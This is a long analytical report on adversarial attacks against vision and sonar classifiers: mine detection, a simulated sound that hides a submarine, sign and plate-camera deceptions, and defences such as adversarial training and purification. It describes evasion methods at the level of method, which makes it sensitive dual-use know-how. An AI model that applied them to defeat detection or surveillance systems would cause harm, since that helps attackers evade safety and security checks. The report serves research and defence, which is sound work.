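A detector's misses on the same stretch of seabed are unlikely to be independent. Guerneve, Loizou and colleagues (2024), in *Terrain characterisation for online adaptability of automated sonar processing*, explain that a complex seabed can both hide real objects from a detector and make it report false ones. Their software estimates how hard each area is by inserting simulated objects at random places in the sonar image, running the detector and counting how many it finds. In a simulated mission, the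 vehicle then went back over the areas with poor scores. They also found that an area's difficulty depends on the direction of view, so a full assessment takes two passes at right angles.

A navy can reduce misses by lowering the detector's threshold, but this causes more false alarms. At its most sensitive setting, the best detector that Steiniger and colleagues tested found 54 of 55 objects in a lake when a mark within two metres counted as a find, and 49 when the mark had to be within one metre. The objects in their data were rocks, cylinders, tyres and wrecks. The detectors also marked small mounds and holes, which have bright and dark sides much like those of a real target.

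That sonar has a resolution of 10 centimetres per pixel, so an image 600 pixels square covers 60 metres by 60, and it takes about 280 such images to cover a square kilometre. One false alarm in ten images would mean 28 per square kilometre. If each took half an hour to check, the team would spend 14 hours on objects that were not mines.

The balance between hiding and appearing attacks is different in mine hunting than on the road. An appearing attack can make a car brake at once, but a false mine only sends someone to look, which delays the hunt. That delay may still help an attacker who wants to keep a shipping lane closed.

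### Project AMMO and the Strait of Hormuz

In April 2026, while its forces were clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz, the US Navy awarded the software company Domino Data Lab a contract of up to $99.7 million to speed up mine detection, according to *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (Stone, 2026). The contract expands the company's part in Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations). *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (Axios, 2025) describes an earlier award for the same project.

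The software combines data from side-scan sonar, cameras and other sensors. The Navy uses it to monitor how well its detection models work in the field, find their failures and send corrected models to the vehicles. Domino says that updating a model to recognise a new kind of mine could once take up to six months and now takes days. Its chief operating officer, Thomas Robinson, told Reuters that vehicles trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones in a week instead of a year.

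Domino Data Lab's *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs* breaks down the time saved differently, reporting that retraining fell from 12 months to 6 days and delivery to the vehicles from 6 months to 6 days. All these figures come from the seller, and they measure speed, not whether an updated model finds more mines than the old one.

RAND's researchers argued that an adversarial patch may become useless once the enemy discovers it and retrains its detector, and a shorter retraining cycle makes that happen sooner. But retraining needs images of the new object, and a detector that misses a mine doesn't flag its image, so someone must first find the mine another way.

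In late August, Admiral Brad Cooper, the regional US commander, said US forces had cleared the strait's recognised shipping lanes. *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran's Mines From Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026) quotes him as crediting Navy divers, Navy SEALs and air power. *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen N R, 2026) adds underwater drones to the list. Cooper did not mention the detection software, so his statement is not evidence for or against it.

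Schuler's report also illustrates how mines that a search may have missed can disrupt shipping. On the day of the report, the Joint Maritime Information Center, which advises merchant ships, warned that drifting or uncharted mines might remain in and near the lanes. About 138 ships a day had passed through the strait in 2025. Over two days in late August, US forces helped 37 through, and other traffic was also far below normal. War and a recent attack on a tanker also kept ships away, so mines explain only part of the fall.

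### Published attacks on sonar images

As of early December 2026, no public study appears to have fooled a mine detector with a real object in the water. The published attacks either altered sonar data or were simulated entirely on a computer. Navies may have run secret trials, and the lack of public ones is weak evidence about whether such an attack would work.

The closest study to mine hunting is *Lambertian-based Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning-based Underwater Side-Scan Sonar Image Classification* (Ma, Jiang and Yu, 2023). Ordinary digital attacks treat each pixel as a number to raise or lower, although a sonar pixel is bright or dark for a physical reason. The researchers' attack, LASA, includes a simple model of that reason, the Lambertian model of reflection. In a version common in sonar work, it gives the brightness of a point as

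brightness = arriving sound × reflectivity × cos(angle)

The angle is between the incoming sound and a line perpendicular to the surface. A surface facing the sonar would look twice as bright as the same surface tilted by 60 degrees.

LASA splits a sonar image into three parameters of the reflection model, uses the gradient to change them, and rebuilds the image from the changed values. This limits the perturbation to forms that the reflection model can produce. A single step cut a well-trained classifier's accuracy to 7.31%, and repeated steps cut it to zero. Random guessing among the data set's three classes would be right about a third of the time, so the attack steered the classifier toward wrong answers rather than just removing useful information. Attacks aimed at a particular wrong label produced it about 97% of the time.

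These digital results are strong, but the classifier did not have to find anything on the seabed. The Lambertian model is a simplification, so an image that fits it may not match any real scene. LASA produces an image file, so an attacker would need access to the vehicle's data to use it.

In *ROSAR*, Aubard, Antal and colleagues (2024) attacked a detector and then tried to strengthen it. The detector's task was to find the walls of a harbour in Portugal in sonar images taken by their vehicle. On one stormy day the sonar kept coming out of the water, which left black lines across the images and made an earlier detector miss walls. The researchers designed one attack to resemble this fault, so it could only darken pixels along chosen lines. Another attack could slightly change every pixel in the image.

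For each detected wall, the researchers used projected gradient descent to find the smallest perturbation limit at which the attack succeeded. They then retrained the detector on the images that had fooled it, a form of adversarial training, and measured the limits again. They report that robustness improved by up to 1.85%.

That figure matches a rise in one median. Before retraining, the attack typically succeeded once it could dim the pixels on the lines by about 4.6%. Afterwards it needed about 6.4%, an increase of 1.85 percentage points. For changes to the whole image, the typical limit nearly doubled, from 0.73% to 1.37% of each pixel's value, but a pixel with a brightness of 120 would still change by less than two levels. The search also stopped after two minutes, so a stronger attack might succeed with smaller changes.

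Retraining also changed how the detector performed on ordinary images. The table gives results for the versions that the researchers chose for their robustness tests, using 148 images from calm conditions with 248 labelled boxes in total.

| Detector | Labelled boxes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82% | 76 |
| Retrained on changes to the whole image | 54% | 15 |
| Retrained on darkened lines | 53% | 24 |
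| Retrained on pasted patches | 39% | 4 |

The researchers regard the retrained detectors as more reliable because they raise far fewer false alarms. That may be a fair judgement for a harbour survey, but a mine hunter would disagree, because the share of missed objects rose from 18% to between 46% and 61%. Part of this rise may only be due to the retrained detectors becoming more cautious. Their average precision, which covers many thresholds, stayed level or rose slightly, so a lower threshold might recover some of the lost detections.

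Results were similar on the stormy images, where the detector retrained on darkened lines found 56% of the boxes, compared with 74% for the original. Its false alarms fell from 143 to 46. So even training aimed at this fault did not help the detector find more walls when the fault was real.

*Training with Noise Adversarial Network* (Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier attempt to make a sonar detector more robust by training it with noise that a second network generated. The review by Aubard, Madureira and colleagues reports that this improved mean average precision by 8.9%. The result is better evidence that the method helps with noise at sea than that it protects against deliberate attacks.

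### A simulated sound that hides a submarine

The study closest to a physical attack concerns submarines. Bassett and colleagues, at the US Naval Postgraduate School, imagined a submarine trying to pass a listening device that classifies sounds with a neural network. The device converts sound into a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is over time. The researchers looked for a second sound that a loudspeaker near the submarine could play to make the network give the wrong answer.

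The attacker controls only what the loudspeaker plays, and the water determines what reaches the device. The researchers included this limit through the wave equation, which describes how sound spreads:

∂²u/∂t² = c²∇²u + f(t)·δ(x − xᵢ) + g(t)·δ(x − xₛ)

- u is the sound pressure at each place and time, and c is the speed of sound in seawater, here 1,525 metres a second.
- The term c²∇²u makes pressure spread outwards, because it pushes each point towards the pressure of its surroundings.
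- g is the submarine's sound and f is the loudspeaker's. The δ terms place each sound at its source.

The attack changes f to raise the network's loss, as other attacks change pixels, but each trial sound must first pass through this equation. The sound must also stay within a band of frequencies, to represent what a real loudspeaker can play. The equation is linear, so the sound at the device is a fixed weighted sum of what the two sources have emitted. The researchers calculated the weights once and reused them instead of solving the equation again for each trial, which made each step 67 to 137 times faster and gradient calculations 87 to 118 times faster.

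Three networks classified between 96% and 98% of the unaltered spectrograms correctly. With the loudspeaker on, two misclassified every spectrogram and the third classified one out of 800 correctly. In one example, the added sound was about a tenth as strong as the submarine's, and the network's confidence that an intruder was present fell from 99% to 0.01%.

The simulated sea was much simpler than a real one. It was a flat square 100 metres on each side, with no surface or seabed to reflect sound. Nothing moved, and a single pure tone represented the submarine. The network had to classify tones of up to 400 hertz as an intruder and higher ones as harmless. A short program that found the strongest frequency could do the same job, and a much fainter second sound would probably not affect its result. The failure therefore seems to come from the networks rather than the task.

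The attacker also had an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers knew the network's weights and computed a new sound for each recording, with its background noise already fixed. At sea, the loudspeaker would have to play before anyone knew what noise the device would pick up. Bassett and colleagues leave finding a sound that works in any noise to future work. Their simulation shows that the physics of sound doesn't rule out such an attack, but a sea trial would have to deal with movement, echoes and unknown noise at once.

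*Adversarial Attacks in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition with Deep Learning Models* (2023) used real recordings of ships but edited the spectrograms directly. The stronger versions of its multi-step attack lowered every network's accuracy by about 70%. Both studies deal with passive sonar, which only receives sound. Side-scan sonar emits sound and records the echoes from silent objects, so neither result applies directly to mine detection.

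### Why road-sign results do not carry over

A sticker works on a camera because it changes the colours a sign reflects. Each pixel in a side-scan image records only brightness, which depends on the object's shape and material and on the angle at which the sound arrives, so a printed pattern has no direct counterpart. An attacker could not adjust the image pixel by pixel, because a physical change that affected one part of the echo would often affect the shadow as well, and would look different from another direction.

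The object also takes up few pixels. At 10 centimetres per pixel, something two metres long and half a metre wide covers about 100 pixels, compared with 1,024 in the smallest road-sign crops. An attacker who relies on the combined effect of many small changes therefore has fewer pixels to alter. Finer sonars, such as synthetic aperture sonar, which combines many pulses into a sharper image, give the defender more detail but also give an attacker more pixels.

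Sonar images are noisy. The vehicle's own machinery, other sonars, marine animals and echoes from the surface all leave traces, and the images have a natural graininess called speckle. Kurakin and colleagues found that random noise could undo most of their finely computed many-step attacks on photographs. Noise would probably disrupt a faint adversarial pattern in a sonar image too, although nobody has measured this for mines.

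Attackers and navies both have little sonar data for training models. Blanford and Williams, in *Understanding model fidelity for training synthetic aperture sonar image classifiers*, note that collecting more can be prohibitively expensive. A review by Aubard, Madureira and colleagues lists public sonar datasets, including one of 1,170 images made for mine detection. An attacker who trained a substitute model on so few images would have little reason to expect an attack to transfer to a navy's own detector. A navy's model, if also trained on few examples, may fail even without an attack. In one study that the review covers, a pipeline detector's average precision was 98% on its training data and 15% on data from another date and height above the seabed.

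An attacker using expectation over transformation would also need to simulate the echo realistically, which is harder than simulating changing views of a flat sign. According to the review, simulated side-scan images still did not match real ones in late 2024.

A car's camera films a sign many times as it approaches, but a side-scan sonar normally records each patch of seabed once per pass, over a few neighbouring pulses. This favours the attacker, because a hiding attack would have to succeed only once or twice instead of dozens of times. A second pass is therefore more valuable from another direction than from the same one.

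### Low-signature mines and decoys

Navies dealt with deception on the seabed long before they used neural networks. Low-signature mines return a weaker or less recognisable echo than ordinary mines. Minelayers have also used decoys, harmless objects that mine hunters must treat as mines until they have checked them.

To be an adversarial example in the strict sense, an object would have to leave an echo and shadow that a person could read correctly but the software would get wrong. Low-signature mines and decoys don't meet this definition. A low-signature mine leaves little for the sonar to detect, so an experienced analyst may miss it too, while a decoy gives the analyst and the software the same good reason to raise an alarm.

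The older methods offer a minelayer the same advantages over a computed deception that RAND saw in camouflage nets. A computed deception would add the most where software alone decides which objects deserve a closer look. Navies are moving in that direction. One aim of Project AMMO, for example, is to make mine detection less dependent on sailors.

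## Reports of vision systems fooled in use

There appears to be no public record of a crash, crime or military loss caused by a computed pattern that fooled a working vision system. Many reports describe accidental errors and simple tricks. The closest thing to a computed attack in use came in August 2026, when a security researcher drove a small Toyota covered in printed vinyl past a number-plate camera in Las Vegas.

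### Signs that were not meant for the car

In 2020, Burger King built an advertisement around a driver's video of a Tesla mistaking one of the chain's roadside signs for a stop sign. The next year, another driver filmed a Tesla's display filling with traffic lights as the car followed a lorry carrying a load of them. Stickers cause similar errors. Lorries and coaches in some European countries show their own speed limit on the back, and Toyota's owner's manuals warn that a sign-like sticker on the vehicle ahead can mislead the sign reader. A man in Arizona tested a driverless Waymo by standing beside the road in a T-shirt printed with a stop sign, and filmed the car stopping for him.

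Except for the T-shirt, these were ordinary errors, since nobody was trying to fool a car. They are relevant to appearing attacks because, in most of them, the model correctly recognised a picture of a sign or a real traffic light, but the car's software failed to determine that it did not apply. Projected phantoms exploit the same failure.

Drivers' videos show far fewer missed signs than false ones, partly because a missed sign is hard to film. A false sign appears on the dashboard, but when a car misses a real one, the display stays blank and an attentive driver stops anyway.

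Some accidental errors have been fatal. In March 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot steered out of its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit a barrier, killing the driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the steering error to limits of the car's vision software, and also blamed the driver's distraction for the crash. A year later, Tencent researchers placed a few stickers on a road that made a Tesla change lanes. The car's data might look similar in both cases, so an investigator would have to find the stickers to tell an attack from a fault.

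### Cardboard, tyres and traffic cones

In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes how engineers working for DARPA spent six days teaching a sensor to detect people while US marines walked around it. On the seventh day, eight marines tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree.

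The system had learned to recognize walking marines, and a moving box does not resemble one. This fits the wider definition of an adversarial example because the marines changed their appearance to cause the error, although they did not compute the change. The account is an anecdote about a prototype, without published data, and the marines had already spent six days with the sensor.

In 2023, satellite pictures showed car tyres laid across the wings of Russian bombers at Engels air base. Some observers took them for crude armour against drones. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane. They could plausibly confuse a weapon that compares live images with stored pictures of a bomber. But there is no public evidence that the tyres saved a bomber, and they would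 do little against a drone flown by a person watching its camera feed.

Simple tricks can also make a system report things that are not there. Tom's Guide's *This Hacker Fools License Plate Readers with Fashion* describes clothes that the designer Kate Rose presented at an earlier DEF CON, a yearly hacking conference in Las Vegas. The clothes carry pictures of number plates, which plate readers record as if they belonged to cars. One shirt spells out the part of the US Constitution that protects people against unreasonable searches. These appearing attacks need no knowledge of the model, because the software reads the text on the clothes correctly.

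Activists in San Francisco found an even cheaper method in 2023, when they immobilised driverless cars by standing a traffic cone on the bonnet.

### The car at DEF CON

Bill Swearingen, a security researcher from Kansas City, runs a project called noRecognition that searches for patterns to defeat surveillance software. On 7 August 2026, at DEF CON, he drove a 2009 Toyota Yaris wrapped in one of these patterns past a camera made by Flock Safety. Flock's cameras read number plates and identify vehicles by features such as make and colour. Bitdefender reported that the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* pointed out that this was a single test and that the account of it came from Swearingen.

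In September, Donut Media, the YouTube channel that had helped wrap the car, released a video with a less impressive result. The camera's software was over 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle, according to Carscoops (2026). The camera still detected the car with the pattern on the bodywork, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

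Swearingen says the camera does not save a picture when its confidence is below 75%. If so, the wrap had to lower the score by only about 15 percentage points. That is much easier than hiding a stop sign from a detector that reports anything above 0.25 or 0.3. The 75% threshold is similar to the lenient cut-off of 0.8 in one of the 2018 sign experiments.

The test also can't show how much of the effect came from the pattern. Windows help make a car look like a car, so covering them with plain vinyl might have worked just as well. A second run with a plain wrap would have settled this, but none of the published accounts mentions one. Swearingen's clothing research uses such a control, according to hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), comparing each patterned garment with a solid black one of the same size and counting only the difference.

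The larger claims about noRecognition are based on digital tests. According to TechSpot, Swearingen says the patterns can defeat all 11 open-source algorithms he tried, including software used in systems associated with Flock, Axon's body cameras and the face-recognition company Clearview AI. *DarkCogswell* lists five models that detect people, four that find faces and two that match faces. It describes none as a vehicle detector, so the result provides little evidence about how the patterns would perform on a wrapped car.

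One of the five person detectors came from the software of a camera already in use. *The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026) says that Swearingen took apart the model file shipped on Flock's cameras. In simulation, clothing that covered the whole body evaded the extracted detector in 148 of 240 trials (61.7%), compared with 90% for a standard public detector. "Defeat" therefore means that the patterns work often but not always.

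Swearingen told Fast Company that a pattern that fools one model often fails on others (*AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?*, 2026). His 31.7 million tests were digital, according to the same article. In June, two months before DEF CON, Startland News' *No Recognition* (2026) still described validating printed fabric against physical cameras as a goal.

Flock, Axon and Clearview AI do not appear to have replied publicly to the demonstration. Independent testers would have trouble checking it. In an article that IPVM dates to March 2024, the ACLU of Minnesota criticised Flock for refusing to let IPVM, which tests surveillance equipment, obtain one of its units. The only published measurements of the wrap come from its designer and the channel that made a video about it.

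Swearingen also has a product to sell. His crowdfunding campaign for patterned clothing had raised $194,103 from 1,138 people by 4 September, according to rawveg. Once the clothes arrive, people who want to avoid detection will be wearing computed patterns. But they won't be able to tell whether the clothes work, because they can't see what a camera's software has logged.

### What the incident records leave out

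The AI Incident Database is the obvious place to look for a successful attack. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) describes it as a public, community-driven collection of AI failures, and links 320 of its incidents to 47 companies. The study counts harms such as discrimination and misinformation as security incidents, so the total does not measure how often anyone fooled a camera. Such a database also includes only failures that somebody recognised and reported.

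Counting every catalogued attack as an attack in use would make the danger look better documented than it is, because some were carried out without malice. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases described as real-world attacks, most of them from ATLAS, a public catalogue kept by the US research organisation MITRE. One of the paper's categories covers such non-malicious attacks by academics, sometimes on systems in commercial use. The DEF CON car is similar, because Swearingen attacked a real product but was not hiding from anyone.

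Surveys of people who build AI systems can find incidents that never reached the press. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) concluded from a survey that attacks on machine learning are less common than ordinary security incidents. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), which surveyed 271 practitioners, notes that people have reported such attacks outside the laboratory, but that few incidents are known. Both surveys cover machine learning in general, so they are weak evidence about vision systems. Practitioners can also report only the attacks they noticed.

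An attack on Flock's plate-reading cameras could easily pass for an ordinary error, judging by the company's own figures. In July 2026, the journalist Joel Feder interviewed Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, after police had wrongly stopped Feder in a borrowed Range Rover. *Flock’s CEO Faced Me After Its Cameras Led to My Wrongful Stop* (Feder, 2026) puts the system's volume at about 20 billion plate readings a month. At the company's advertised success rate of 99%, about 200 million of those would be wrong. Langley did not dispute the arithmetic but said that false alerts mattered more, and that the system stores doubtful readings without alerting the police.

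If 1,000 drivers had a sticker that always spoiled the reading, and each passed ten cameras a day, they would cause 300,000 bad readings a month, or 0.15% of the total. Watching the overall error rate would not reveal them, especially as that rate is uncertain. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) cites a report from Roseville, California, that the town's Flock cameras read plates correctly only 29% of the time.

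A wrap like Swearingen's would be even harder to find. A spoiled reading leaves a stored picture, but if the software never detects a vehicle, there may be nothing to review.

Even a well-documented failure can be hard to explain. Feder's stop began when a police officer entered an incomplete plate number in a national database. The camera matched the partial number to the Range Rover's plate, and the local police did not compare the full plate with the entry. Only a journalist's persistence established that the camera had not misread the plate. Most people whom a camera misses have no reason to complain.

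### Easier methods, or attacks that nobody noticed

The simplest explanation for the small number of reports is that attackers have better options. RAND's researchers made this argument about camouflage nets, and attacks on Flock surveillance cameras in the US now provide a good deal of evidence for it. *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026) describes a man in Minnesota who blocks a Flock camera a few times a week with a sign taped to a roof rake. Circuit Magazine, citing a review of local news by the US broadcaster NPR, reports vandalism in at least 36 states. People have sawn down the poles, painted over the lenses and shot at the cameras.

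*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), which draws on evaluations of deployed systems, found that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify any real attacker who had computed gradients. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) also warns that attacks in the wild may not resemble the sophisticated ones researchers study. This could change even if attackers learn no new skills, because they can buy a hoodie with an adversarial pattern already printed on it.

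But the comparison with vandalism is not entirely fair, because local news covers sawn-off camera poles and not cars that a camera fails to log. Vandalism would be reported far more often even if people used both methods equally.

How much the silence proves depends on the chance that someone recognises a successful attack and makes it public. If that chance is d for each attack, independently of the others, then

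probability that n attacks leave no public record = (1 − d)ⁿ

If d, the chance that a successful attack becomes known, is 10%, a hundred successful attacks would almost certainly have produced at least one known case, since the chance of none is about 0.003%. If d is 1%, the chance of none is 37%, so it would be unsurprising to have no known cases.

Nobody has measured d, but it must vary a great deal between uses. It is probably highest when stickers on a road sign cause a serious crash, because the stickers stay on the sign and investigators visit the scene. The lack of known cases is therefore reasonable evidence that such attacks are rare. The evidence is weaker for projected images, which leave nothing behind, and for false signs that make a car brake for a moment, which may never lead to an investigation. For surveillance cameras, d may be close to zero, so the lack of known cases is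 almost no evidence of how many people have escaped detection.

Military cases are the hardest to judge, because the people most likely to recognise an attack have reasons to keep quiet. An army that has fooled an enemy's system wants to be able to do it again, and the enemy doesn't want to reveal a weakness. The tyres on the bombers are known publicly only because commercial satellites photographed them, and the pictures can't show whether any missile missed because of the tyres.

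## Tests of defences built into the model

Some defences change how a model learns, and others alter or check each picture before the model labels it. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for such defences, counts more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness, but few of the methods in them have withstood later attacks. Barton, Jatho and Berzins (2021) wrote of the narrow defences proposed since 2013 that "None of the defenses survived counter testing" in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, a report for the US Navy. Adversarial training has done better, since stronger attacks have lowered its scores without breaking it.

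### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples made against it, so that it learns to resist them. Mądry and colleagues wrote it in 2017 as a minimisation over a maximisation:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of J(x + δ, y) ], where no value in δ is larger than ε

Here θ stands for the network's weights, E for the average over training images x with true labels y, and J for the loss. The maximisation is the attack, which finds the permitted perturbation δ that raises the loss most for each image. The minimisation is ordinary training, but on the attacked images.

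Suppose that with one set of weights, a model's loss on a photograph of a stop sign is 0.05, rising to 4 under the worst permitted perturbation. With another set, the loss rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Ordinary training favours the first set because it gives Stop a probability of 0.95 on the clean photograph, compared with 0.82 for the second. Adversarial training favours the second set because it still gives Stop a probability of 0.55 under attack, when the first gives only 0.02.

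The example also shows why resistance to attack reduces accuracy. The second network classifies the clean photograph with less confidence, and it might misclassify a harder one. To resist attack, a network must rely less on the predictive but fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described, and it classifies fewer images correctly as a result.

Nobody can solve the maximisation exactly for a large network, so researchers usually approximate it with ten steps of projected gradient descent on every training image. They have to recompute the attacks throughout training because each update to the weights changes the gradients. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that one such training step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

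Their best network needed 300 million computer-generated training pictures and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. That is a lot of computing for a network that sorts 32-by-32-pixel pictures into ten classes. They used results from many smaller networks to predict that more computing would slowly raise accuracy under attack, up to a ceiling of about 90%. Matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, which they equated to running 25,000 of the AI chips of the time for 3,000 years.

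People also scored only about 90% on the attacked pictures in a small trial. The perturbation had changed roughly a tenth of the pictures so much that the original labels no longer fitted. A perfect score on this test is therefore the wrong target, since a network would have to label a picture "horse", for example, when people no longer see a horse in it.

### Scores on clean and attacked images

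RobustBench tests each model with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists them as two versions of projected gradient descent, FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. An image counts as correct only if the model labels it correctly under all four.

The table compares scores on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and on ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). The model in the last row comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) and is not the leaderboard's top entry. The limit is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value, out of 255.

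| Test images | Model | Limit | Correct, clean | Correct, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary network | 8 | 94.8% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mądry and colleagues | 8 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 8 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Leaderboard's best | 8 | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet | Leaderboard's best | 4 | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet | AdvXL | 4 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

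The best CIFAR-10 network still loses about a fifth of its correct answers when an attacker changes each value by at most 3% of the brightness range. Scores on ImageNet are higher than those on CIFAR-100, but the ImageNet test allows changes only half as large. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, reached 71.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet, slightly above AdvXL. The leaderboard is out of date, as its newest model is from 2024 (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*).

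Bunzel mainly complains that papers on robust models rarely report how accurate an ordinary model would have been. He compared 186 robust models from the leaderboard with ordinary ones. Where he had a published score for exactly the same network design, the robust version was on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, 8.5 points on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. The best ordinary model of any design gets 99.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images right, and the best robust one makes nearly 13 times as many mistakes on the same images.

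Whether that is a good bargain depends on how common attacks are. Suppose the 99.5% model fails on every attacked image and a share q of all images are attacked. The robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only if

73.7 · q > 5.8 · (1 − q)

which means that q has to exceed about 7%. No road has altered signs at anything like that rate. A carmaker might still accept the cost if a deliberate error were much more dangerous than an accidental one, but for most uses this calculation goes against adversarial training. The harbour-wall detector in the sonar studies, which missed more walls after its retraining, had the same problem.

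The robust scores may also be too high. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that the huge sets of generated training pictures contain many that closely resemble the test images. Training on only the most similar 1% could give about as much robustness as training on the full set. Some of the progress since 2018 may therefore come from networks having, in effect, seen the test images during training, and they might score lower on new photographs.

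### Defences that hid the gradient

Many other defences scored well at first because they disabled the attack used to test them. A gradient attack uses the slope of the network's loss to choose how to change each pixel. A defence might round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the network reads it. Values of 120 and 121 both become 128, so a small change to a pixel usually has no effect on the loss. The slope is then zero almost everywhere, which gives the attack no direction to follow. Images that fool the network still exist, and an attacker could find them by another method.

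Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named this problem "obfuscated gradients" in 2018. They examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted, found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and beat six of those completely and the other partly. For steps such as rounding, they ran the defence as normal but computed the gradient using a smooth approximation of the step. If a defence altered the picture at random, they averaged the gradient over many random versions, as in expectation over transformation.

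RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard includes several similar cases. One defence keeps only the strongest outputs in each layer, which makes the loss change erratically. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 18.5%, and more attempts with two of AutoAttack's four attacks reduced it to 7.4%. Another entry's score fell from 71.3% to 64.2% after the evaluation added attacks computed on the public network it was built from. Four others are about 90% accurate on clean images but less than 1.4% accurate under attack.

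MeanSparse, a more recent method, takes a finished robust network and adds a step that removes minor variations in each layer's outputs. In tests with AutoAttack, this appeared to raise the best CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 73.7% to 75.3%. An adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, then used a smooth approximation of the added step and reduced accuracy to 73.1%, slightly below the network without MeanSparse. The same happened with another CIFAR-10 network and one on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard. The top ImageNet entry in the table also uses MeanSparse, so its 62.1% may not survive a similar test.

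### What a fair test requires

These failures have changed what researchers accept as evidence. A convincing test now has to include the following:

- The researchers say exactly what the attacker may change and by how much, and assume that the attacker knows the defence.
- They attack the whole system, including any step that cleans or checks the image, and work around steps that have no useful gradient.
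- They also try attacks that need no gradients and attacks transferred from other models. If these do better than the white-box attack, the defence is probably hiding its gradient.
- They let the attacker make unlimited changes. An attack that still fails under those conditions must be faulty, since it could replace the picture with a different one.
- They report accuracy on clean images beside that of an ordinary model.

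AutoAttack makes part of this testing routine. *Auto-ART* reports that when AutoAttack's designers tried it on more than 50 defended models, they often found that the original robustness figures were over ten percentage points too high. But a fixed set of attacks can't be suited to every defence. A later attack, designed for cases in which one part of the loss overwhelms the gradient of another, beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. RobustBench therefore accepts adaptive results from outsiders and lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found. That figure is still an upper limit on a model's true robustness, because a better attack could lower it.

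### Finding a patch and cleaning the picture

The leaderboards leave out patches because they limit how much each pixel value can change. In 2019 Tong Wu, Liang Tong and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik found that training against faint perturbations had limited effect against attacks such as the stickered stop sign and the patterned eyeglass frames. They had much more success when they trained networks on pictures containing small rectangles computed to mislead them.

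One defence is to find the patch and cover it. Computed patches are often busier than the scene around them, so a program can look for regions with unusually irregular pixel values and blank them out before the model sees the image. But brick walls and trees are also busy, and an attacker who knows the rule can make a smoother patch. The image generators used in recent attacks on sign readers already produce large, smooth shapes. In 2020 Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues reported that simple white-box attacks easily broke most existing patch defences that preprocessed the image.

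A program can also flag an altered picture instead of repairing it. *Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin* describes a test of this by Bouhlal and Brust at the German Aerospace Center, using satellite images of ships. They altered the image files and trained a second model to recognise the altered ones from three sources: the picture itself, the ship-finding model's behaviour, and the computer's temperature, memory and power use. The picture supplied most of the useful evidence. The ship-finding model's behaviour helped detect some attacks, and the hardware readings were mostly noise.

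Most of the alterations in this study were blur, random noise or inverted brightness, and the two gradient attacks targeted only the ship-finding model. An adaptive attacker, who knew about the alarm, would try to fool both models at once. The study is useful evidence about which signals are worth monitoring on a small onboard computer, but it does not show that the alarm would work against such an attacker.

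A more ambitious defence is to clean the picture with a generative model before classifying it. In diffusion purification, the defender adds random noise to the picture, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and restore a natural-looking image. The noise must be strong enough to drown out the perturbation without erasing the object. The method works better against faint changes to the whole image than against patches, because a bold patch survives noise about as well as the object does.

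Early tests of purification looked promising, partly because the attacks were poor. A diffusion model runs the picture through a network many times, so the gradient takes a lot of computation and is easy to get wrong. This made the defence's weaknesses hard to find, as rounding does, but on a larger scale. In 2025 Andre Kassis and colleagues found such gradient errors in earlier tests, and their corrected adaptive attacks sharply reduced the protection.

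### How PatchCleanser certifies an image

A certified defence avoids this contest because it comes with a proof that, for a given image, no patch up to a stated size can change the model's answer, whatever the patch's pattern or position. Chiang and colleagues built the first such defence, but training it took so much computation that it worked only on small networks and small images.

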